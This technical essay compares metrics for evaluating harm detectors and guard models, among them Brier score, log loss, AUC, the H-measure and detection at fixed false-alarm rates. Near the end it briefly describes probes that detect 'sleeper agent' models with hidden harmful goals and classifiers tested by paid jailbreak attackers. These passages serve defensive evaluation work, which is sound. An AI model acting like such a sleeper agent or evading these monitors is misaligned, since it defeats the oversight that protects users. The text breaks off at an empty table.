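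Most guard models fit the upper left. A company that releases one to the public can't know whether a tutoring service for children or a platform for crime writers will use it, and the two would set very different thresholds. But few researchers use the measures in that cell. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, on machine learning in general; FAccT, on fairness and accountability; and CHIL, on health. Among the papers with binary classifiers, 56% at ICML and 61% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 79% reported AUC and 34% reported accuracy. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. (The paper also gives a figure of under 5%, which refers to log loss in one passage and to ICML in another.)

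The survey is good evidence of which measures are popular, but weaker evidence that they are the wrong ones. A stronger model confirmed the pattern, and the researchers checked a few papers by hand. The stronger model also judged that nearly all the papers dealt with separate decisions rather than quotas. The claim that the papers use mismatched measures depends on that judgment, but the researchers left it out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning.

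### The Brier score as an average cost

To see why the Brier score belongs in the table, take one item with a stated probability p, and suppose that each user flags it if p is at least their own c. If the item is harmless, users with c up to p raise a false alarm, and each pays c. Adding this up over all cost ratios gives

∫ c dc, from 0 to p, = p²/2

If the item is harmful, users with c above p miss it, and each pays 1 − c:

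∫ (1 − c) dc, from p to 1, = (1 − p)²/2

Both results are half the squared error, (p − y)²/2. Averaging over all items gives

Brier score = 2 × average of Cost(c), with c spread evenly from 0 to 1

Flores and colleagues state this theorem without the factor of 2, as if the Brier score were the average cost. When a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, the factor is needed, and the proof in their appendix ends with it. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, avoid the problem by scaling the two costs to sum to 2. Omitting the factor never changes which detector ranks first, but it would double any cost estimate based on a Brier score.

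Detectors A and B from the previous section can serve as a check. A puts 90 of the 100 harmful items in an upper group of 400, and B puts 40 of them in an upper group with no harmless items. Their Brier scores were 0.080 and 0.056, so their average costs should be half those values, 0.040 and 0.028. Integrating their costs directly gives the same figures.

The derivation assumes that users take the stated probability at face value and set their threshold at c. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011), which proves the same result, calls this the score-driven method. The result explains why miscalibration and sharpness can be measured in the same unit. Users of a poorly calibrated detector put their thresholds in the wrong place, and users of a detector with little sharpness have no good place to put them. Both problems cause false alarms and misses, and the Brier score counts these errors at the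 same rate whichever problem caused them.

Millard and colleagues call the plot of cost against c a Brier curve, and others call it a Murphy curve. If the costs are scaled to sum to 2, the area under the curve is the Brier score. A second curve shows the detector's cost at each c with the best possible threshold, and the gap between the two curves is the cost of miscalibration.

Wrongly stating 0.3 for its lower group nearly doubled B's Brier score, but the error affects only users with a c between 0.0625 and 0.3, who flag the whole group when they should let it through. Recalibrating B is urgent for them, but it would not change any decisions for someone with a c of 0.5.

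### Log loss and extreme cost ratios

Log loss is also an average of costs, but the cost at each c is weighted by 1/[c(1 − c)] before integrating. For a harmful item, the factor 1 − c cancels, and the integral of 1/c from p to 1 is −ln p. For a harmless item, the integral of 1/(1 − c) from 0 to p is −ln(1 − p). These are the two cases of log loss, with no factor of 2 needed.

Log loss gives a weight of 4 at c = 0.5, about 11 at c = 0.1 and about 101 at c = 0.01. The weight rises in the same way towards c = 1, where false alarms are much worse than misses. Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of c, so the range from 0.001 to 0.01 counts about as much as the range from 0.01 to 0.1. The Brier score gives the second range ten times the weight of the first.

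For A, cost ratios below 0.1 contribute 6% of the Brier score and 23% of the log loss. For B, the figures are 14% and 38%. Log loss is therefore better than the Brier score for anyone who worries mainly about misses, but it still gives a lot of weight to higher cost ratios. B has the lower log loss overall, even though A does better at cost ratios below 0.1.

The weights have no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can make log loss infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable that the rule treats calling a very unlikely event impossible as "an unforgivable sin". The infinite penalty is easier to defend for a harm detector, because a probability of 0 means that no user should flag the item, however bad a miss would be. But a guard model with polarised scores will sometimes give a harmful item a probability of 0, and an infinite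 score doesn't help in comparing two such models. Researchers usually limit the range of the probabilities before scoring them.

The choice of weights can also matter in training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, rewarding each copy with a different proper scoring rule, and tested them on 965 new questions. All five rules reward honest probabilities in theory, but they produced noticeably different forecasters. The copy trained with log loss had the lowest calibration error, 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the one trained with the Brier score. A rule with its weight concentrated around c = 0.5 produced the highest error of the five, 0.095, which was still better than the untrained model's 0.110. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller gaps could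 be noise.

### Thresholds that nobody would use

The most serious challenge to the Brier score as a measure of usefulness comes from medicine. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) describe a group of cancer patients, 20% of whom have cancer in nearby lymph nodes because it has spread. Removing the nodes is fairly benign, but if the surgeon leaves cancerous ones in place, the cancer comes back. Two tests are available.

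| | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 50% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 50% |
| Brier score, stating only 0 or 1 | 0.140 | 0.410 |
| Brier score, stating calibrated probabilities | 0.117 | 0.139 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.098 | 0.169 |

Any sensible surgeon would choose the sensitive test, but the specific test has the better Brier score on either calculation. Operating on everybody, with a net benefit of 0.158, would also be better than relying on the specific test. But treated as a forecast that every patient has the disease, it has a very poor Brier score of 0.800.

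Net benefit is the measure that Assel and colleagues recommend instead. It counts hits and subtracts false alarms at a rate set by the threshold:

Net benefit = hits / N − [c / (1 − c)] × false alarms / N

At a threshold of 5%, 19 false alarms cancel out one hit. The sensitive test finds 19 cases and raises 40 false alarms per 100 patients, so its net benefit is 0.19 − 0.40/19 = 0.169. An increase of 0.01 in net benefit is equivalent to finding one more case per 100 patients with no extra false alarms.

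This looks like a rival to the cost model, but Flores and colleagues show that it is the same thing on a different scale:

Net benefit = base rate − Cost(c) / (1 − c)

At any single threshold, the detector with the lower cost therefore has the higher net benefit, as Millard and colleagues also prove. The disagreement in the surgical example comes entirely from averaging over thresholds. If the tests output only 0 or 1, their costs are equal at c = 0.2, and the sensitive test is better below that point while the specific test is better above it. The Brier score spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1, so 80% of the weight falls on cost ratios where the specific test is better, although no surgeon would require that much certainty before such a mild operation.

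*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) compares two miscalibrated forecasts, 0 and 25%, for an event with a true chance of 10%. The forecast of 0 has the better expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.1125, because it is closer to the true chance. Suppose the event is harm and c is 0.05. A user given the forecast of 0 lets the item through, at an expected loss of 0.095, while a user given the forecast of 25% flags it, at an expected loss of 0.045. When misses are much worse than false alarms, overestimating the danger is the safer mistake, but the Brier score doesn't account for the direction of the error.

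Assel and colleagues object only to using the Brier score to decide which test doctors should adopt. They say they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models, and they acknowledge that they didn't examine versions of the score with different penalties for false positives and false negatives.

### Averaging over plausible costs

Flores and colleagues accept the diagnosis and change the range. If nobody would use a c above 0.1, the average should stop at 0.1. For a range from u to v, their bounded Brier score needs no integration. Raise every probability below u to u and lower every probability above v to v, and call the result p\*. Do the same to the outcomes, and call the result y\*. Then

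Average cost from u to v = [mean of (y − p\*)² − mean of (y − y\*)²] / [2(v − u)]

The published theorem again omits the factor of 2. For detector A and a range from 0 to 0.1, the two means are 0.0858 and 0.0810. Dividing their difference, 0.0048, by 0.2 gives A an average loss of 0.024. B's average loss over the same range is 0.038, so the ranking has reversed.

| Cost ratio c | Cost of A | Cost of B |
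|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| 0.20 | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Average, 0 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Average, 0 to 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.038 |

The losses from A and B cross at c = 0.139, and below that point A is never worse. When c is under 0.0167, users of either detector should flag everything, so the two are equal. Between 0.0167 and 0.0625, B is useless because even its lower-risk group is risky enough to flag. At c = 0.05, for example, a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms. A raises 310 false alarms and misses 10 harmful items, which is equivalent to 500 false alarms. B's users flag all 1,000 items, which raises 900 false alarms.

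B's strength is identifying 40 harmful items with certainty. But someone who flags everything above 10% gains nothing from the difference between 10% and 100%, and that difference doesn't improve B's bounded score.

For the same reason, the bounded score barely penalises some kinds of miscalibration. The polarised version of A, which states only 0 and 1, had four times the calibrated version's Brier score. But its average loss from 0 to 0.1 is 0.025, barely higher than the calibrated version's 0.024 and well below that of the calibrated B. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. A user who knows c needs only that items scoring above c have harm rates above c, and that items scoring below it have harm rates below it. A user who is unsure of c needs this to hold across the plausible range, but calibration elsewhere doesn't affect any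 decision.

The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because outside the range dishonest probabilities can score as well as honest ones. A team that expects to use its detector's probabilities for other purposes should check their calibration separately.

Flores and colleagues tested their bounded score on a simulation modelled on the one by Assel and colleagues, averaging over cost ratios from 5% to 20%. The score ranked the sensitive test first and ordered the eight tests and models almost as net benefit at 5% does. The exception was flagging everybody, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%. Their reproduction of the simulation seems to contain an error, because the supposedly well-calibrated model has a worse Brier score (0.17) than a version that underestimates risk (0.15). In a large sample, recalibration that keeps the predictions in the same order can't make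 the Brier score worse, and Assel and colleagues report 0.139 and 0.154 for the same pair. The apparent error doesn't undermine the comparison between the bounded score and net benefit, since both were calculated on the same simulated models.

The same kind of reversal can occur with real data. Guidelines on giving the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer set the risk threshold between 1.66% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict this risk, one of which they had adjusted to focus on a 2% threshold. The adjusted model had the worst Brier score, 0.042 against 0.026 for the other three. But it had the best bounded score over the range of thresholds doctors use, about 18% lower than the others'.

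The result depends on the range. If the range starts from 0, A has the lower average cost as long as the upper limit is below about 0.24. One alternative is to favour some cost ratios without excluding any. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes scores of this kind for medical risk models. Flores and colleagues discuss a version whose weights follow a Beta(2, 8) distribution, which peaks at c = 0.125 and has a long right tail. A has the lower cost at the peak, but B has the lower average cost (0.046, against 0.055 for A) because 64% of the weight lies above 0.139. An expert asked for the most plausible cost ratio could easily choose this curve without realising how much the tail affects the result, so it is safer to ask for the lowest and highest plausible values.

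A team choosing a harm detector can get those values by asking how many harmless items it would flag to catch one more harmful item. If the answer is "at least 9, but no more than 99", then c lies between 0.01 and 0.1. The team should then choose A, although B has the better Brier score, the better log loss and the better accuracy at 0.5. When a missed harm is far worse than a false alarm, the ordinary Brier score mostly measures performance at thresholds the team will never use. The argument for scoring probabilities still holds, but it supports the bounded version. As the plausible range narrows, that version comes closer to measuring the loss from decisions at a single threshold.

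## The case for scoring the ranking

To choose between A and B by the harm their errors cause, someone has to judge how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. AUC doesn't require that judgment. It is 0.778 for A and 0.700 for B, and anyone with the same scores and labels will get the same numbers. This objectivity helps explain AUC's popularity. Hand and Anagnostopoulos estimated that more than 6,000 papers a year used AUC to measure classifiers (*When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate …*, 2013).

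### Artificial test sets and arbitrary scores

A test set with a realistic base rate may contain very few harmful items, so developers often use equal numbers of harmful and harmless items instead. This doesn't distort AUC, as long as the items within each class are still typical. AUC compares harmful items with harmless ones, and changing the base rate changes only the number of comparisons.

The Brier score is more sensitive than AUC to the share of harmful items in the test set. Suppose a developer tests A and B on a balanced set, and each detector flags the same share of each class as before. A's Brier score rises from 0.080 to 0.327 and B's from 0.056 to 0.266. Both detectors are perfectly calibrated on real traffic, yet they now score worse than giving every item a probability of 0.5, which would score 0.250. Precision in A's upper group also rises, from 22.5% in the original data to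 72% in the balanced set.

The drawback of AUC is that it doesn't show how many flags will be wrong. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) gives the example of a fraud detector that catches 99% of fraudulent transactions and passes 99% of legitimate ones. If the detector gave only two scores, its AUC would be 0.99. But if one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the flagged transactions are legitimate.

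AUC also works with scores that aren't probabilities. A probe's raw output can be any real number, and a commercial moderation service may return a severity rating with no stated meaning. Such services were a problem for Liu and colleagues' study of calibration, but one can still compute their AUC. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, notes that rank-based measures make very different algorithms comparable, though they don't measure calibration.

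### A review queue

The ranking matters most when a team reads the K most suspicious conversations each day. Whether the team reads a conversation then depends on the scores of all the others. The team might skip a conversation scored at 0.9 during an attack and read one scored at 0.2 on a quiet day. If the team knows K in advance, it can judge a detector by counting the harmful conversations in the top K. If K varies with staffing, the team needs an average over different values of K, which AUC provides.

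Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives the relevant formula. If the team is equally likely to review any share of the items from 0% to 100%, then

Average detection rate = b/2 + (1 − b) × AUC

where b is the base rate. The result is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.778 = 75% for A and 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.700 = 68% for B.

However, nearly all teams are more likely to read 5% of their traffic than 90%. The next table shows how many of the 100 harmful items a team would find, on average, if it broke ties at random.

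| Items reviewed, of 1,000 | Found with A | Found with B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 40 |
| 100 | 23 | 44 |
| 200 | 45 | 50 |
| 400 | 90 | 63 |
| 700 | 95 | 81 |

B is better for any team that reviews up to 230 items, and A has the higher AUC only because it does better on longer queues. A team that expects to review between 50 and 200 items should compare the average number of harmful items found over that range, which is 28 with A and 45 with B.

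*Is the new model better?* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared two models that predict ovarian failure in survivors of childhood cancer, using 875 patients, of whom 50 had the condition. The first model used the prescribed radiation dose and had an AUC of 0.96, while the second used an estimate of the dose that reached the ovaries and had an AUC of 0.94. But the second model put 37 patients in its high-risk group, 30 of whom had the condition, while the first put 13 in its group, 6 of whom had it. The second model also had a much better Brier skill score, 0.50 against 0.23. With only 50 cases, the small difference in AUC could be chance, but a clinic looking for patients to treat would clearly want the second model.

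### Temperature scaling

Another argument for AUC is that it does not measure miscalibration, which recalibration can often repair. Temperature scaling, one of the simplest methods, uses the difference d between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits. For a detector that gives only a probability p, d is ln[p / (1 − p)].

1. Collect a labelled sample, separate from both the training data and the final test set.
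2. Find d for each item in the sample.
3. Choose a temperature T above 0 and convert each d to a new probability, 1 / [1 + exp(−d/T)].
4. Calculate the log loss, and repeat step 3 with other temperatures to find the one with the lowest loss.
5. Use that temperature for all new items.

A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. Suppose a detector gives every item a d of either 4 or −4, which means a probability of 98% or 2%. In the labelled sample, 88% of the items with a d of 4 are harmful, as are 12% of those with a d of −4. The best temperature is 2, which halves d and gives probabilities of 88% and 12%.

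Adjusting T alone can't correct every kind of miscalibration, because dividing d by T never changes its sign and so can't move an item's score across 0.5. If a detector gives a score of 0.6 to a group of items of which only 20% are harmful, the developer also needs to add a constant to d/T and fit it together with T.

### What recalibration cannot repair

Temperature scaling is a strictly increasing map, meaning that a higher original score always gives a higher new score. It is easy to prove that no such map changes AUC. Let g be the map, and take one harmful item with score s₁ and one harmless item with score s₀:

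- If s₁ > s₀, then g(s₁) > g(s₀), and the pair still counts as 1.
- If s₁ = s₀, then g(s₁) = g(s₀), and the pair still counts as ½.
- If s₁ < s₀, then g(s₁) < g(s₀), and the pair still counts as 0.

Every pair contributes what it did before, so the average is the same.

Sharpness, the variance of the harm rates, doesn't change either. A strictly increasing map gives two items the same new score only if they had the same old score, so each group of items sharing a score keeps the same items and the same harm rate.

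A map that merges groups can only reduce sharpness. If it merges n₁ items with harm rate r₁ and n₂ items with harm rate r₂, in a test set of N items, sharpness falls by

[n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (r₁ − r₂)² / N

Merging A's two groups would remove all of its sharpness, 0.0104. No map can add sharpness, because items with the same score always stay in the same group.

The proof applies to one map on one score. If a developer uses the highest of Iris Content Guard's 14 category scores, giving each category its own temperature could reorder the items. Rounding can also create ties that recalibration can't undo, as when a detector reports both 0.996 and 0.9999 as 1.00, so the logits are worth saving.

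A team that will recalibrate whichever detector it chooses should therefore compare the candidates on sharpness, not on the raw Brier score. For example, the version of B that outputs 0.3 for its lower group has a worse raw score than A but a better one after recalibration. The team can recalibrate every candidate on one labelled sample and compare their Brier scores on another. Flores and colleagues point out that searching for the best threshold for a known cost ratio has the same effect as recalibrating, so a team that does this also has little reason to care about raw calibration.

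This is a good argument for ignoring calibration, but not for choosing AUC in particular. Sharpness also ignores calibration, and B is the sharper detector. To prefer AUC, one needs a reason to prefer how it weights different thresholds.

### Hand's objection and the H-measure

Hand argues that AUC's weights make no sense when a system decides on each item separately. Suppose a detector is calibrated and each user sets the best threshold for their own cost ratio c. The average cost then depends on how common each value of c is among the users. Hand shows that if the users' cost ratios have the same distribution as the detector's own scores, then

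Average cost = 2b(1 − b)(1 − AUC)

So AUC can be read as an average cost over imagined users, but those users change with the detector. For A, 40% of them have a c of 0.225 and 60% have a c of 0.0167. For B, 96% have a c of 0.0625 and 4% have a c of 1, so they don't mind misses at all. The average costs are 0.040 for A and 0.054 for B, but the two populations have no cost ratio in common. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

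If one detector's ROC curve is never below the other's, the objection doesn't change which detector ranks higher. But Hand expects curves to cross often, because developers tend to compare similar versions of the same classifier. He cites a study in which one classifier dominated the others on only one of ten datasets.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, fixes the distribution of c in advance and uses it for every detector:

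H = 1 − L / L_max

Here L is the detector's average loss when it uses the best threshold for each c, and L_max is the average loss of a detector whose scores carry no information. H is 0 for such a detector and 1 for a perfect one. If all values of c had equal weight, H would equal the Brier skill score after ideal recalibration, so the H-measure is in effect a form of sharpness with adjustable weights.

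Hand thought equal weights gave too much importance to extreme cost ratios, and proposed a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which peaks at c = 0.5. That is a poor default for rare harms. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later heard from researchers with base rates as low as 0.032%, and in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) they moved the peak to the base rate b by using Beta(1 + b, 2 − b). They also give a way to centre the distribution on an expert's guess. A team fairly sure that c is near 0.05 could use Beta(3, 39).

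| Weights on c | H for A | H for B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.116 | 0.375 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.063 | 0.393 |
| Beta(1.1, 1.9), the newer default | 0.145 | 0.369 |
| Beta(3, 39), an expert's guess | 0.458 | 0.214 |

The newer default weighting peaks at 0.1, where A has the lower cost, but B still scores better overall because 79% of the weight lies above 0.139, the point where the two detectors' costs are equal. Neither default suits a team that cares mainly about misses.

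Hand's evidence that the choice between AUC and H matters in practice is weak. In a small set of bank customers, one model had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, while another had a higher AUC, 0.591, and a lower H, 0.035. But both models are close to useless, and their H values differ by only 0.003.

### The reply from Flach and colleagues

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reject the assumption that users always find the best threshold. Many users don't know how to find it, and the best threshold on one sample may not be the best on the next. They instead pick an item at random and use its score as the threshold. They draw c separately, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the costs of a false alarm and a miss sum to 1, the average cost is

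b(1 − b)(1 − AUC) + [b² + (1 − b)²] / 4

(The published formula is twice this because its costs sum to 2.) The second term depends only on the base rate, so a higher AUC always means a lower average cost. The distribution of c is now the same for every detector, which removes the inconsistency Hand identified.

But no sensible operator would block prompts with these thresholds, because they do worse than flagging nothing. Flagging nothing would give an average loss of 0.05, whereas the formula gives 0.225 for A and 0.232 for B. Even a detector with a perfect ranking would have an average loss of 0.205.

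Hand and Anagnostopoulos replied in 2013 that using a random item's score as the threshold amounts to reviewing a random share of the items. They accept that AUC is coherent for a review queue, where the threshold should depend on the other items' scores, but object that it treats every share as equally likely. They also show that Hand's objection doesn't depend on costs, because AUC still implies a different mix of probability thresholds for each detector if one averages accuracy instead.

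Flach and colleagues also point out that the H-measure is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that Beta(2, 2) is no less arbitrary than equal weights. Hand had already conceded that the choice was arbitrary, but the H-measure is meant to apply the same choice to every detector.

The two sides agree on the algebra. Flach and colleagues are right that AUC is a consistent measure of ranking, and that it can be linked to costs without changing the weights for each detector. Hand is right that cost ratios depend on the problem, not the detector, and that AUC doesn't hold them fixed when users choose their thresholds well. Baranovski draws the same distinction. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later recommended choosing a threshold-setting method that fits what is known about the deployment, then comparing expected losses. On that advice, AUC suits a review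 queue whose length could be almost anything. For a guard model that blocks prompts one at a time, the H-measure or the bounded Brier score is a better fit, weighted towards plausible cost ratios.

### When an honest ranking scores worse

Byrne proves that AUC does not always reward an honest ranking, which puts items with a higher chance of harm first. AUC is therefore not proper in general. In the paper's example, four items have chances of 1/2, 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16, but their outcomes are linked, so only three combinations are possible.

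| Harmful items | Probability | AUC, honest order | AUC, item 3 moved to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 only | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 only | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected AUC | | 31/48 = 0.646 | 33/48 = 0.688 |

Moving item 3 above items 1 and 2, which are more likely to be harmful, improves the expected AUC because AUC divides by the number of harmful–harmless pairs. When item 3 is harmful, it is the only harmful item, so its rank determines the whole AUC, whereas items 1 and 2 each determine only part of it when they are harmful.

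The problem can't arise if the forecaster knows the number of harmful items in advance, or if the outcomes are independent. It also can't arise if the outcomes are independent once some unknown factor is known, as long as that factor never changes the correct order of the items. If the factor does change the order, a dishonest ranking can have a higher expected AUC than the honest one. Byrne gives an example with 100 items and two equally plausible models that disagree about whether a certain feature makes a positive outcome more likely. The honest ranking has an expected AUC of 0.496, and the reverse ranking has 0.504.

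These effects are small, and Byrne describes the dependence in both examples as quite extreme. AUC should be safe to use on a large test set of separately collected prompts. The risk is greater for small batches full of rewordings of one attack, which may all be harmful or all harmless depending on how the annotators read the policy. The number of correctly ordered pairs, with ties counted as half, is always proper for rankings if one doesn't divide it by the total. A team that tests on many small batches should therefore sum these counts across batches instead of averaging the AUCs.

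AUC fails much more badly if a detector receives each item's label before it scores the next item. The detector can then score every new item above all the earlier harmless items and below all the earlier harmful ones, which keeps the ranking perfect whatever the new label is. It gets an AUC of 1 without using any item's content, so anyone who measures AUC on live traffic should freeze the detector before the first labels come back.

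## The case for scoring decisions at a chosen threshold

The Brier score, AUC and the H-measure all average over many thresholds, but a company that blocks prompts usually applies one. If it blocks everything that scores 0.8 or above, the detector's performance at 0.3 doesn't affect its users. On this view, the company should first choose a threshold and then compare detectors only on the decisions they make there. The common decision measures differ mainly in how that threshold is chosen.

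### Accuracy and F1

In the cost model of Flores and colleagues, accuracy equals 1 − 2 × Cost(0.5), so flagging a group of items raises accuracy only if more than half of them are harmful. This is hard to achieve when harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of prompts are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 prompts, it misses 10 harmful ones and wrongly flags 999 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 98.99%. A detector that never flags anything misses all 100 harmful prompts but has an accuracy of 99.9%.

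Detector A from the earlier sections shows the same problem. Flagging its upper group catches 90 of the 100 harmful items but lowers accuracy from 90% to 68%. Accuracy is therefore a poor standard for judging other measures. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) makes this objection to a critique of AUC that used accuracy as its gold standard.

F1 avoids rewarding a detector that never flags, because it ignores correct passes. It can also be written as

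F1 = 2 × hits / (flagged items + harmful items)

However, F1 depends on the mix of items in the test set. *A generalization of ROC AUC for binary classifiers* points out that F1 assumes a population with a particular ratio of the two classes. The next table shows the results when A and B each flag their upper group, first at the original base rate of 10% and then on a balanced test set.

| | A | B | Flagging everything |
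|---|---|---|---|
| F1, 10% harmful | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| F1, 50% harmful | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

B is clearly better on the original data, but on the balanced set it does worse than flagging everything. Neither detector has changed.

F1 also contains an implicit cost ratio. Flagging one more item with a true chance of harm q adds, on average, 2q to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator. This raises F1 only if q is more than half the current F1. A team that maximises F1 therefore behaves as if c were 0.18 for A and 0.29 for B. Hand objected to AUC because its implied cost ratios change with the detector, and the same objection applies to F1.

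### Detection at a fixed false alarm rate

A more common approach in security work is to limit false alarms to a set rate, such as 1% of harmless items, and compare detection rates at that limit. Ovalle and colleagues did this with a 5% limit. The false alarm rate is calculated only from harmless items and the detection rate only from harmful ones, so an artificial mix of the two doesn't distort either rate.

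Rozenshteyn, whose background is in differential privacy, argued for this approach in a forum post, *PSA*. The post asks alignment researchers to report detection rates at false alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale. On such a plot, false alarm rates from 0.1% to 1% take up as much width as those from 10% to 100%.

The argument comes from research on privacy attacks, which try to extract sensitive facts about people from a model. An attack that is confidently right about one person in 1,000 and guesses about everyone else can have the same AUC as an attack that does slightly better than guessing on everyone, but only the first is a serious threat to anyone.

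Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of the people who have a sensitive trait with certainty and scores everyone else at random. Its AUC is 0.5005, which looks worthless. But at a false alarm rate of 0.001%, it finds 0.101% of the people with the trait, about a hundred times as many as guessing would. Another attack with the same AUC but a small advantage spread evenly across people would find barely more than 0.001% at that false alarm rate. According to Rozenshteyn, published privacy attacks became easier to compare once researchers began reporting detection at very low false alarm rates.

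The post responded to work in which Anthropic trained linear probes on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful goal that they act on only in certain circumstances. The probes predicted when a model was about to act on its goal, with AUCs above 0.99. But a detector can have an AUC of 0.99 and still catch nothing at any false alarm rate below 1%. This happens if 1% of harmless items score above every harmful item and the other 99% score below them all. Anthropic's plots zoomed in on false alarm rates from 0 to 5%, so readers could estimate detection at 1% but not at 0.1%. A reply to *PSA* provided a version of the main plot with logarithmic axes, and a table of all three detection rates.

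A and B show the same contrast. Here each detector flags whole groups only, without picking tied items at random.

| False alarm budget | Harmful items A catches | Harmful items B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 40% |
| 1% | 0% | 40% |
| 5% | 0% | 40% |
| 35% | 90% | 40% |

A's upper group contains 34% of the harmless items, so A can't flag anything under a low limit on false alarms. B can flag its upper group with no false alarms. Detection at a 1% false alarm rate therefore ranks B above A, as the full Brier score does and AUC does not.

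It also disagrees with the bounded Brier score, which favoured A for cost ratios up to 0.1. At c = 0.05, which means the operator considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, A's average cost is 0.025 if it flags its upper group. With a 1% budget, the best available choice is B, at a cost of 0.057, so keeping to the budget more than doubles the operator's cost.

One possible reply is that the damage from false alarms may not rise in proportion to their number. Wrongly blocking a few prompts annoys a few users, but a chatbot that blocked a third of harmless prompts would soon lose most of its users. A fixed penalty per false alarm doesn't capture this, but a budget for false alarms does, roughly. Another reply is that harm is usually much rarer than in this example, and the policy Youden index helps to show why that matters.

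### The policy Youden index

Baranovski's comparison of AUC and the Brier score used J, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate at a given cutoff. The same paper proposes a measure for operators who already know how they will act on the scores. Let π be the probability that the operator acts on an item with a given score. A company might block everything above 0.9, review a random half of the items between 0.5 and 0.9, and ignore the rest, in which case π is 1, 0.5 or 0. Then

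Policy Youden index = average π among harmful items − average π among harmless items

If the operator uses a single threshold, this is just J at that threshold.

Baranovski gives the example of a lender who can fund three loans. Two models rank the same ten applicants, five of whom would repay. In the table, 1 means the applicant repays and 0 means the applicant defaults.

| | Applicants, best score first | AUC | Repaid, of top three | J for top three |
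|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Second model | 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 | 0.72 | 3 | 0.6 |

The lender should use the second model, although its AUC is lower. For ten applicants with different scores, AUC is ½ plus a tenth of the sum of J over nine cutoffs, from the top one applicant to the top nine. The first model's higher AUC comes from cutoffs at fourth place and below, where this lender makes no loans.

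One could instead calculate AUC using only the pairs that the lender treats differently, approving one applicant and refusing the other. Baranovski defines such a measure but warns against ranking models by it, because a cautious model is judged on fewer pairs. A model that approves only one applicant, a good one, gets a perfect 1 with a J of 0.2. A model that approves three good applicants and one bad one gets 0.86, even though its J is 0.4.

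The weakness of J is that it gives the two classes equal weight, which Baranovski acknowledges amounts to a cost ratio that depends on the base rate. Setting c equal to the base rate b in the cost formula gives

Cost(b) = b(1 − b)(1 − J)

Ranking detectors by J is therefore the same as ranking them by their loss when the threshold c equals the base rate b. If 0.1% of items are harmful, a miss then counts as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. On a balanced test set, the two errors count equally, and accuracy is (1 + J)/2.

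An operator with a different cost ratio can use a weighted version, detection rate − k × false alarm rate, where

k = [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − b) / b]

For c = 0.05, k is 0.47 at a base rate of 10% and 53 at a base rate of 0.1%. At the lower base rate, each extra percentage point of false alarms has to bring 53 extra points of detection to be worthwhile. Above a false alarm rate of 1.9%, even a detector that caught every harmful item would do worse than flagging nothing. The operator who cares 19 times as much about misses should therefore choose B rather than A at this base rate, because A's upper group contains too many harmless items to be worth flagging. When harms are rare, even people who worry mostly about misses have good reason to compare detectors at low false alarm rates.

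### What laboratories report

Laboratories that build detectors for their own models tend to report their headline results at fixed thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses, that defend against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one with the highest detection rate on a set of jailbreaks, subject to several caps on false alarms. One cap allowed false alarms on at most 5% of single-turn questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then ran the system on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, where it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

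A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of their main classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. To measure robustness, they paid people to attack each system and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities found. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

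| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
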